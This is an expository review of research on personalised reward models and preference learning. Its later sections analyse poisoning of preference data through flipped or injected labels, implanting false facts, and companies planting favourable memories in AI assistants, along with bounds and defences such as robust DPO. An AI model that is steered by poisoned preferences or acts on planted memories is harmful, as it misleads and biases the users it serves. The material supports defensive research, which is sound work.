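For the PRISM dataset (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 crowdworkers described themselves and what they wanted from an AI, then talked to chatbots, often about values or controversial topics. Each person rated opening answers from up to four of 21 models, continued with the model whose answer they rated highest, and chose between two of its answers at every later turn (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026).

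*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which paid annotators chose among four answers at each turn. Each choice yields three preference pairs, one for each rejected answer.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, from 75 countries | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
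| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per person | 19 | 67 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

(A separate survey by the same team had 15,000 participants, a number that some later papers give as the size of Community Alignment.)

Zhang and colleagues argue that PRISM hides differences in taste because its chatbots gave similar answers. Someone who would like a religious reply to a message about grief can't choose one if all four replies are secular. On everyday requests, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from a chatbot included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values, a technique that Community Alignment uses, raised this to 60%. The team also tried to train models towards particular values, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers. Fine-tuning on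 PRISM's original answers had little effect, while fine-tuning on the more diverse answers produced win rates of about 70% to 90%.

### Splitting the reward into shared and personal parts

The most direct test comes from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, a November 2026 paper by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues. Their method, RBD, keeps LoRe's formula but splits each user's weights in two:

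r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

All users share w̄, and δ_u is one user's deviation from it. If the shared weights were 0.80 for brevity and 0.50 for formality, a user with weights of 1.04 and 0.35 would have deviations of 0.24 and −0.15. V w̄ is the population direction, the part of the reward common to all users. Setting every deviation to zero after training leaves a single reward for all users, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the deviations contribute.

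Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 1,029 PRISM participants and to 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each. They took the embeddings from an existing reward model, which they left unchanged.

On Community Alignment, that reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and RBD predicted 67.0%. Removing the personal terms changed RBD's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same without the penalty on large deviations, which might have suppressed those terms, and when only annotators with at least 200 or 250 pairs were included. On both data sets, a reward fitted to another user chosen at random predicted a person's choices about as well as the reward fitted to that person.

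The shared part, by contrast, carried over to new people very well. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves and trained on each separately. The population direction learned from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the direction learned from that other half itself.

They also tried few-shot adaptation, on Community Alignment only. They learned V and w̄ from 140 annotators, then fitted just the deviations for 60 new ones. The population direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new annotators' choices, and adaptation never beat this. Accuracy was 65.4% with five preference pairs from each person, 65.5% with ten, 66.3% with 25 and 66.1% with 50. The loss of 1.2 points at five pairs is about as large as the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 1.3 points), so it is weak evidence that adaptation does harm, but better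 evidence that five pairs don't help.

### Whether RBD could have detected personal tastes

A method may find nothing because it is insensitive, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data where they knew personal tastes existed. They created 60 artificial users with different likes and dislikes, who all judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. The reward fitted to an artificial user predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than a reward fitted to another user did. For real people, the difference was about zero.

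Next, they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. They chose one direction in the embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. Without the added preference, accuracy was 54%. With an added preference half as large as the typical difference between two responses, accuracy rose to 83%, using only 15 pairs per user. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for RBD to find a strong, simple preference.

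These controls don't test whether the embeddings capture real people's tastes. In both, the researchers defined the tastes within the embeddings, so RBD only had to recover tastes that were certain to be there. The embeddings come from a reward model trained to predict one taste for everybody, which may have discarded much of what people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues failed to personalise an ordinary reward model by refitting its last layer, which gives some reason to suspect this.

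Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one reward model for the embeddings, and that their results don't rule out preferences that are weaker or encoded differently. Even among the artificial users, RBD matched only about half to the taste planted in them. They therefore found that this model gets no reliable benefit from personal terms on these data, which is far from showing that people share one taste.

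### The formatting error in LoRe's code

The published results, by contrast, had favoured LoRe. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model trained on everyone's choices.

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code and found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could pick out the rejected response from its punctuation, in both the training and test data, without learning anything about preferences. With this error, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. Once both responses had the same format, it fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

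The 98% comes from running the released code, not from LoRe's paper. But the LoRe team told Eldagla and colleagues that the error had affected the paper's results, so the 8.5-point lead on PRISM no longer counts as evidence for personalisation.

On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than the original reward model. It predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training data. RBD, which penalises large weights, predicted 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of new ones. LoRe's failure here was therefore due more to how it was trained than to the idea of shared base rewards.

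### Evidence in favour of personalisation

SynthesizeMe's personas and quoted examples improve predictions for real people. For their tests, Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five preference pairs, prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language models' judgements differed. This left 131 people from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. The filtering favours personalisation by design, because it removes many cases where one answer is better for everybody.

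A 70-billion-parameter Llama given no information about the user correctly predicted 56.7% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 54.4% on PRISM. SynthesizeMe's best versions raised these to 62.0% and 57.8%. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional preference pair the user supplied. Across seven other language models, the method improved accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons. The exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, which were already the most accurate there.

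However, a reward model fine-tuned on pooled choices, with no information about the individual, scored 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding personas raised this to 72.2% and 64.0%, but both gains are well within the margin of error. The unpersonalised Llama had never seen how people in these data sets choose, so some of SynthesizeMe's benefit may come from showing it typical choices. Giving Llama another user's examples would have tested this, but no version in the main comparison does so.

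Kirk and colleagues ran the largest study in which people judged models personalised for them. In 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned, two years after giving their original ratings, and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an 8-billion-parameter Llama with no further training;
- the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices;
- a personalised version trained with P-RLHF;
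- a Llama whose prompt contained the person's demographic details, in some cases with a written profile.

Participants chose the P-RLHF model's opening answer as their favourite 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5% of the time, a borderline statistically significant difference. They chose the original Llama's answer 22.0% of the time and the prompted Llama's 17.7%. After whole conversations, participants rated the P-RLHF model 5.8 points out of 100 above the original and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. The 1.5-point difference between the two was statistically significant, but the pooled model achieved about three quarters of the improvement by training on other people's choices.

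Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gap, because 92% of participants said that what they had written about their preferences two years earlier still held. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalise to some extent. Different people ask about different topics, so a model can suit them by learning what kind of answer suits each topic.

The prompted model did badly largely because its answers were shorter, and Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts. Even with stronger models, people don't always prefer answers that use information about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, written with or without their own memories. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7%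 of the time and the one without 41.9%. When it was instructed to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% with and 49.3% without. A cautious instruction reversed the preference, with 43.3% for the answer with memories and 40.6% for the one without.

The same study produced a reward model that correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people outside its training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. The reward model takes each person's memories as input but uses them in the same way for everyone. Good personalisation may therefore depend partly on preferences people share about when an answer should use personal information.

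### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The "generic" column below refers to the original reward model for Eldagla and colleagues, the unpersonalised Llama judge for Ryan and colleagues, and the untrained Llama for Kirk and colleagues.

| Test | Generic | Trained on pooled choices | Personalised as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment, accuracy (Eldagla and colleagues) | 64.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
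| Chatbot Arena, accuracy (Ryan and colleagues) | 56.7% | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| PRISM, accuracy (Ryan and colleagues) | 54.4% | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| PRISM participants' ratings, 0–100 (Kirk and colleagues) | baseline | +4.3 | +5.8 |

In every row, most or all of the gain comes from learning what people in general prefer. If a study compares a personalised system only with a generic one, the benefit it attributes to personalisation will therefore include this larger effect. The human evaluation of PReF by Shenfeld and colleagues has this weakness too.

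The amount of data per person can't fully explain the small differences in the last column, because the Community Alignment annotators supplied far more pairs than PRISM's participants, yet RBD found no benefit. The representation is a more plausible cause. P-RLHF trains the whole language model together with the users' vectors, so it can learn distinctions that a fixed embedding lacks. But it also differs from ordinary DPO in its training objective and its extra parameters. No participant judged a model using another person's vectors, so the 1.5 points may not come from fitting the individual.

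The choice of measure also matters, because accounting for real differences between people can improve one measure without changing another. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated how generously each PRISM participant used the 0–100 rating scale and how strongly their ratings varied with the reward. Correcting for these habits reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% but left accuracy on preference pairs at exactly 68.3%, because raising or stretching all of one person's scores doesn't change which answer comes first.

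Some of the remaining error is also impossible to remove. Ten participants in the ChatGPT memory study judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If people pick the answer they really prefer with probability q each time, two sittings agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so even a perfect model of the person would predict only 80% of their choices. If instead 36% of the pairs were clear-cut and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would still be 68%, but a perfect model would predict only 68% of choices. If PRISM's participants are similarly consistent, a shared reward with 63% accuracy leaves between 5 and 17 points to gain, some of which could come from a better shared reward rather than from personalisation. This estimate is rough because it rests on 75 repeated comparisons from a different task.

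### Why constructed users overstate success

Constructed users tend to have preferences that the method under test can represent. In PersonalLLM, a common benchmark, each user is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. Bose and colleagues reported 93.8% accuracy for LoRe on the benchmark's most diverse users. VPL's two main user types were perfectly consistent and always disagreed with each other. Real people are inconsistent, often agree with one another, and may care about things that no one listed in advance. Even so, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a recent method for personalised reward models, relies on PersonalLLM and on two data sets built like VPL's.

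A language model playing real people can help compare models on average, but it is poor at predicting individual preferences, which personalisation depends on. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and stated preferences and had it repeat their experiment as that person. The simulated participants ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones, but they picked the individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This rose to 40% when GPT-4o read the person's conversations. For comparison, real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

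Language models are also unreliable at judging whether personalisation has worked. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models predicted whether researchers would be satisfied with personalised research reports, but did no better than always giving the most common answer.

### Controls for a claim of personalisation

A convincing test must compare the personalised model with a shared one trained on the same people's choices. Switching off the personal part of a trained model is a useful check, but it can overstate the benefit of personalisation if the model has come to depend on that part. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this in a system that uses a person's past articles to categorise news. Hiding the history from the trained system lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points, but with the history it was only 2.3 points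 more accurate than a system trained without histories from the start.

The test should also substitute another user's vector or record. If the substitute works equally well, the system has not learned anything specific to the person. The result depends on which other user is chosen. In the news experiment, a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but that history also covered different topics, and the articles' category labels alone reproduced 86% of the effect. A similar user's history lowered it by only 3.6 points. In a further experiment, the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was 3.2 points for people the system had trained on and 0.65 points for new people, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore replaces individual entries in a profile with other people's entries on closely matching content.

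Evaluators should also be tested with scrambled profiles. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that couldn't see the user's profile preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing it the profile reduced this to 54.8%, but scrambling the profile removed only 57% of that reduction, and the rest came from having any profile to read.

Finally, the training and test data should not share prompts. If someone chooses one answer from four, the three resulting pairs all contain the chosen answer. Splitting the pairs at random can put that answer in both the training and the test data, so a flexible model can memorise that it was chosen. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole conversation turns. Holding out turns would not have exposed the formatting error in LoRe's code, because the brackets appeared in every prompt. Swapping users' weights would have exposed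 it, because every base reward had converged on detecting the brackets, so any user's weights would have given the same predictions.

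## Corrupted comparisons in the shared training data

The stray brackets in LoRe's data reached every base reward by accident. Someone who controls some of the accounts or labels in the shared training pool could cause similar damage on purpose, for example to make the model favour a product, repeat a false claim or misjudge what is safe when it answers other people. Nearly all research on such attacks covers ordinary preference training, where everybody shares one reward.

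### Random noise, flipped labels and injected pairs

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 comparisons between a concise answer and a detailed one, and people chose the concise answer in 600 of them. Random noise reverses each label with the same probability. If it reverses 30% of them, the concise answer still wins by 540 to 460. The reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16 but keeps its sign. The noise would have to reverse 50% of the labels to erase the majority.

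An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs only 101 flips to turn a 600 to 400 split into 499 to 501. If the attacker can only inject new pairs, it takes 201, because each injected pair adds a vote to one side without removing one from the other.

An attacker may also target a single subject. Suppose only 20 pairs in a pool of a million concern it, and real people prefer the first answer 12 to 8. Flipping three labels, or 0.0003% of the pool, makes the split 9 to 11. If the reward model treats that subject separately from the rest, then at β = 0.1 the best model under the objective goes from favouring the first answer 58 to 1 to favouring the second about 7 to 1.

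Experiments with reward models show a similar contrast, though they use different measures. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping about 16% of the labels in HH-RLHF halved a small reward model's average margin between chosen and rejected responses. Halving the margin of a model 23 times larger took swaps of 33%. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, chosen for their relevance to safety. The reward models became worse at judging safety, but at some of these levels they did about as well on ordinary chat as a model trained on clean data. A developer who checked only general quality could easily miss the damage.

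A correction for random noise can even help an attacker. One standard correction takes the flip rate ε as known and works backwards from the share s of recorded choices that favour an answer:

true share = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With 30% random flips, the recorded share of concise choices is 54%, and the formula recovers the true share of 60%. But if an attacker flips 300 labels, all from concise to detailed, the recorded share is 30% and the formula returns zero. The correction assumes that random noise has hidden an even stronger preference for detail, so it exaggerates the effect of the attack.

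Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested the correction on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped. They report the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on the clean labels, so lower is better. When the flips were random, the correction reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010. When an attacker chose the flips to push the model towards a particular target, the correction raised the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079.

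False labels can also come from ordinary labellers who misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the other labellers report.

### How much injected data is enough

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference training can teach a model false facts in addition to a different style. With direct access to the training data, they made 200 of 2,000 examples favour false statements about imaginary creatures. The trained 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

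That experiment gives the attacker more power than an ordinary user has. Hillel and colleagues also report that a single user who controls only prompts and votes can use hundreds of interactions to implant false facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news. The attack works only if the provider trains on those votes, which would make up much less than 10% of a large pool.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how many pairs an attacker must inject to make training produce a model of the attacker's choice. For both RLHF and DPO, it proves an upper bound on this number that grows in proportion to the number of clean pairs. The small example shows why, since reversing a 600 to 400 split takes 201 injected pairs and reversing a 6,000 to 4,000 split takes 2,001.

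It is tempting to conclude that a large pool is safe. But an upper bound gives a number of pairs that is enough, and the attacker may get by with fewer. For safety, a developer needs a lower bound. Nika and colleagues prove one for DPO, which, leaving out rounding and the attacker's tolerance for error, is

injected pairs ≥ 3.6 × λ × d² − n

Here n is the number of clean pairs, d is the distance between the starting model's parameters and those of the attacker's target, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the starting model. With λ = 1 and d = 10, the attacker needs at least 160 pairs if there are 200 clean ones. With 1,000 clean pairs the bound is negative, so the theory guarantees no protection for a large pool, which is the case that matters.

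The proofs also assume an unusually capable attacker, who knows the clean data and the training method and can find a pair of texts that differ in any desired way. A real attacker would presumably need more pairs. Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the attacker's target is from the starting model, the better DPO resists the attack compared with RLHF, because DPO tends to keep the model closer to where it started.

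Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, which seems to conflict with a bound proportional to the size of the pool. Both may be true if the clean pairs that counteract an attack are those that bear on the attacker's subject. Another million comparisons about recipes and emails would then do little to protect a subject with 20 pairs. In the models that Nika and colleagues analyse, by contrast, all pairs help to determine the same small set of parameters, so most clean data counteract the attack.

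### Small sets of chosen flips

An attacker who flips existing labels may find that the pool lacks the right pairs to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analysed this problem for DPO with log-linear models, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each answer's probability. Flipping one label in such a model changes the direction of training by a vector that stays fixed throughout training. A set of flips succeeds if its vectors together cancel the clean data's pull away from the attacker's target.

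If the features are scaled to a length of at most one, each vector has a length of at most 2β. If the clean data pull with strength G, the attacker therefore needs at least G / (2β) flips, which is 15 when G = 3 and β = 0.1. Fifteen are enough only if all the vectors have full length and point the same way. If they are all at right angles, the attacker needs 225, because the combined length grows with the square root of the number of flips. If no two vectors have a correlation above 0.1, the attacker needs at least 44. A pool in which comparisons differ in many unrelated ways is therefore harder to corrupt with a few flips.

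A developer who knows these quantities can sometimes prove that no set of K flips will reach a given target. Failing the test doesn't show that an attack exists, and deciding whether one does is computationally hard in general.

In one experiment with 50 comparisons from Reddit, flipping seven labels left the trained model about 19 times closer to the target than to the clean model. But Yang, Xu and Lai had built the target from seven flips, so they knew it was reachable. In their later paper, they tested a harder target, the reverse of what the clean data teach. With 6,000 pairs from each of three data sets, flipping 5% of the labels cancelled only about 30% of the clean data's effect, and flipping 30% cancelled between 83% and 90%. Reversing all of a model's preferences thus takes many flipped labels, at least with this attack. Neither experiment tested a narrow target such as one rare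 subject.

### Robust DPO

The later paper also proposes a defence that assumes at most K of the N labels are false and removes the K pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if they had been flipped. It does not try to identify the false labels. In a log-linear model, the developer can calculate these effects before training. A softer version keeps the K pairs but gives them less weight.

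The guarantee limits how far the training direction can be from the one that the full, clean data would give:

error ≤ (error from removing good pairs) + K × s / (N − K)

where s is the largest effect that flipping any remaining pair could have. The second term is there because the attacker may have flipped pairs that survive the trimming. If K is 1% of the pool, the total is at most about 0.06β, which is small compared with the longest training direction that clean data could produce, 2β. If K is 30%, the worst case is about 2.06β, so the guarantee allows the direction to be completely wrong.

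To turn this into a limit on the final model, Yang and colleagues assume that training stays within a bounded region around the starting point. They then divide the error by a measure of how sharply the training loss curves. This measure may be very small, which would make the limit loose. The developer must also know a true upper limit on the number of false labels. The proof does not cover ordinary language model training, where the features change, so the effect of flipping a label varies as training proceeds.

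These are the divergences from the clean model on the 160,000 Reddit comparisons, again with 30% of the labels flipped. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting parameters.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
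| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trimming works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that the method removes. Against the targeted attack, it does worse than no defence because it removes only 42% of the flipped pairs, and the other pairs it removes are good data. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the penalty. A method designed for changes in the population of users does slightly better still, at 0.103.

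These defences also move the model away from the clean one when nobody is attacking. Trimming 30% of a clean pool produced a divergence of 0.018 (0.007 for the softer version), and the penalty alone produced 0.069. On the smaller data sets, with 5% of the labels flipped, the defences that used the penalty produced models about twice as far from the clean model as plain DPO did. Yang and colleagues measured distance from the clean model but not the quality of the answers, so the effect on users is unknown.

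Other guarantees are similarly narrow. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies robustness against attackers who adapt as data arrive, but its test on feedback data used a simple reward model with fixed text features. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) offers a post-training method in which the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the data set's size. With 100 times as much data, the attacker needs ten times as many false preferences, but they make up only a tenth as large a share of the data.

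### What personalisation might change

No one appears to have published an experiment on how poisoning the shared training pool of a personalised reward model affects other users. Poddar and colleagues did give VPL false labels, but these were random errors in the example choices of the user being modelled. The rest of this discussion of personalised models is therefore inferred from how they work.

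The shared parts are the obvious weakness. If false accounts distort VPL's encoder, it may infer the wrong preferences from a real user's honest choices, and that user has no way to correct it. A distorted base reward would affect users just as widely. Suppose the false accounts prefer concise answers and also answers that praise a certain shop. Training could merge the two preferences into a single base reward. If the system then correctly inferred that a real user likes concise answers, it would also give that user answers that praise the shop.

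A separate vector for each user may limit the damage. Suppose a model has one shared weight on brevity and a personal deviation for each account, as in RBD. Of 1,000 accounts, 900 belong to real people whose true weight is 1, and 100 are false accounts that behave as if theirs were −1. If every account supplies plenty of choices and training minimises the sum of squared deviations, the shared weight is the average, 0.8. Real users get a deviation of +0.2, which restores their weight to 1, and the false accounts get −1.8, so the false preferences end up mostly in the false accounts' own vectors.

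The protection is strongest for people with long records and weakest for new users, who depend most on the shared part. With no recorded choices, new users start from the shared weight of 0.8 and move away from it only as they supply evidence. More extreme accounts would do more harm. For example, 100 accounts with a weight of −9 would bring the shared weight down to zero.

It also requires a model that relies on its personal vectors. On the real data that Eldagla and colleagues tested, switching off RBD's personal terms made almost no difference. Such a model is in practice a single shared reward, so there is little reason to expect it to resist poisoning any better than a non-personalised model would.

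If the false accounts' choices have nothing to do with any real taste, one base reward might instead come to represent those accounts alone, and honest users would put little weight on it. That base reward would be wasted, which matters more in a model with six or eight of them than in one with 50. LoRe also gives every user equal weight, so a false account with a handful of choices counts as much as a real person with hundreds.

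Personalisation probably reduces one motive for false reporting. A labeller who wants concise answers has to outvote everyone else to get them from a single shared model, but can get them from a personalised model by choosing honestly. Personalisation does not remove the motive for people who want to change what others see.

Detection, however, becomes harder, because a filter for accounts that keep disagreeing with the majority would remove some of the people a personalised system is meant to serve. Trimming has a related problem, since it removes the pairs whose responses differ most, and those pairs may reveal the most about a person's taste.

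### Evidence from recommender systems

LoRe borrowed its shared factors and personal vectors from recommender systems, which are the closest case that researchers have tested. People have long used fake accounts to promote products on these systems.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, simulated an attacker who uses a small number of accounts to get a chosen item into other users' top 20 recommendations. Earlier attacks usually needed accounts equal to at least 1% of the user base. On book data from Amazon, with a recommender based on shared factors, accounts equal to 0.05% of the users (500 on a platform with a million users) put the item in the top 20 for 0.38% of the real users tested. Doubling the number of accounts raised this to 1.14%. The closest earlier attack achieved zero in both cases.

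A small group of accounts affected other people here despite the personal vectors, although more than 98% of the users tested never saw the item. Mao and colleagues gave the attacker part of the training data and did not include a platform's usual defences, such as fraud detection and limits on registration. Those defences may now be weaker. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes fake users, run by a language model, that were harder for two detection methods to identify than earlier kinds.

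Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, provides some evidence on containment. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and others rate them. The standard model explains a rating by the rater's generosity, the note's quality, and the match between the rater's ideology and the note's. Quality is comparable to the population direction, and ideology to personal taste. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) adds a weight for each rater, which rises when the rater's ratings track the estimated quality of notes after adjusting for ideology.

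They tested it on 45 million real ratings, after replacing the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with partisan, random or always favourable ones. A corrupted rater had a lower weight than an honest one in about 96% of pairs. Corrupted raters had an average weight of 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 1.00 to 1.12 for honest raters, so they kept about half their influence. The weights were barely correlated with how ideological a rater was (−0.075), which suggests that a system can discount unreliable accounts without discounting people just for having strong views.

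Goyal and colleagues report that the weights also substantially reduced how far simulated coordinated attacks moved the targeted notes, but they claim protection only against naive behaviour. They point out that the standard model treats a new rater as ideologically neutral, and neutral raters have the most effect on a note's estimated quality. A new false account in a system like RBD would have a similar advantage, because its deviation would start near zero and the model would at first attribute its choices to the taste everyone shares.

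Attacks on recommenders are only partly comparable to attacks on language models. A recommender usually learns separate parameters for each item, so false accounts can promote one book without affecting most others. A reward model scores text, so a preference planted in one answer may spread to every answer with similar wording, or honest comparisons of similar text may counteract it. A slightly higher score can also have less effect in a recommender, where it may move a book from 25th place to 19th and users can still ignore it. In a language model with β = 0.1, an extra 0.4 of reward makes an answer about 55 times more likely relative to the alternatives, and the user sees only one answer.

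## False entries in one user's record

Someone who adds false entries to a single user's record can mislead the system about that user without altering the shared training pool. In the two-type example, four concise choices and one detailed one gave odds of 64 to 1 that the user is the concise type. Each false detailed choice divides those odds by 4, so three of them bring the odds to even, and a fourth makes the wrong type four times as likely as the right one. An attacker who can alter existing entries can get the same result by reversing two concise choices, since the first reversal cuts the odds to 4 to 1 and the second cuts them to 1 to 4.

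Tilting then magnifies the mistake. At β = 0.1, three false entries change the answers from almost all concise to an even mix of concise and detailed, and a fourth makes nearly all of them detailed.

Weights on shared base rewards are just as easy to move. The user with eight recorded choices had weights of 1.04 for brevity and 0.35 for formality. If an attacker adds three choices of a long, casual answer over a brief, formal one, the record shows the user picking the brief, formal answer in only four of eight such comparisons. The refitted weights are 0.35 for brevity and −0.35 for formality, so the user's mild liking for formality is now recorded as a mild dislike.

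A few false choices can mislead any method that learns from a few real ones. A longer record gives some protection. After 50 choices, a concise-type user will have picked the concise answer about 40 times and the detailed answer about 10 times, so an attacker needs about 30 false entries to cancel the lead. But a longer record also makes the method slower to adapt when the user's preference really changes. If this user comes to prefer detailed answers and picks them 80% of the time, it will take about 50 more choices for the two counts to be equal.

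A model can also seem robust because it hardly uses the evidence. *Using Context Is Not Enough* describes a test of reward models that read a user's past choices in the prompt. Reversing the labels on those choices, to describe a user with the opposite tastes, left 85.95% of the models' correct predictions unchanged. Yet including the past choices had raised training accuracy on one data set from 48% to 97%. The models were apparently using the content of the examples, such as which questions the user had been asked, more than which answers the user had chosen. False labels would therefore have little effect on them, but an attacker who added new text might still influence them. The paper's own method adjusts a small set of weights after each preference pair. Swapping the pair's labels reverses the adjustment, so false choices affect the method as much as true ones.

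### Random errors and deliberate ones

VPL still outperformed the single reward model when Poddar and colleagues flipped 25% of the example choices that its encoder reads, and longer lists of examples helped. With 50% flipped, the examples contained no information about the user, and VPL did no better than the single reward model.

These flips were random, so the test measures tolerance of noise and is only weak evidence of resistance to an adversary. Suppose a record contains six concise choices and two detailed ones, which gives odds of 256 to 1 that the user prefers concise answers. Flipping two of the eight at random reduces the lead from four choices to two on average, which still leaves odds of 16 to 1. An attacker would flip two of the concise choices, leaving four of each and no evidence either way, or could flip more than half of the record so that it indicated the opposite preference.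 Real records, unlike those of VPL's simulated users, also contain honest mistakes before anyone tampers with them.

One half is also a limit in theory. In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026) study a recommender that learns a user's priorities from requests, such as one for a cheap and clean hotel. A share ε of these requests arrives with the priorities scrambled. They prove that once ε reaches one half, no method can reliably recover the true priorities, however many requests it collects. Below one half, their lower bound on the error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.4, the bound is five times as high as with clean requests, and making up for that would take 25 times as many requests.

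Their own method gives every request a correction term and penalises the corrections, so most shrink to zero and only requests that fit badly with the rest keep one. This works almost as well as having clean data when false requests are rare. The method also uses data on how much the user liked each recommendation, and relies more on this feedback as corruption increases. A new user with five honest entries has little such protection, because five false entries would make up half the record.

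### Attempts to plant memories

When the record is a text profile, an attacker may need only one false entry to mislead the system, even if the rest of the profile is accurate. For example, a sentence saying that the user trusts a certain shop can be enough if the system stores it and later treats it as true.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 attempts by 31 companies, over 60 days, to make AI assistants remember them favourably. The companies were all real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, where biased advice could do serious harm. The effects varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft counted attempts, not the number of users who ended up with a false memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues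 (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, later showed that assistants can store false memories about a user and act on them in separate conversations.

### Why a system cannot simply refuse changes

The simplest defence would be to reject any new claim that contradicts the record, but this would also lock in preferences the user has outgrown.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured how often people's preferences change. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. Large changes therefore do not seem rare, although some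 of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in scales, and participants had picked preferences they thought might change.

The team used these figures to build a benchmark of 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. From time to time a life event changes a user's preferences. In one example, a woman who enjoys being guided to an answer by questions becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never the change in preference. A model must then choose among five responses, one of which fits the old preference.

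The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though only by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated response 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. Outdated preferences therefore explain only a small part of the errors. The scores are also low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history.

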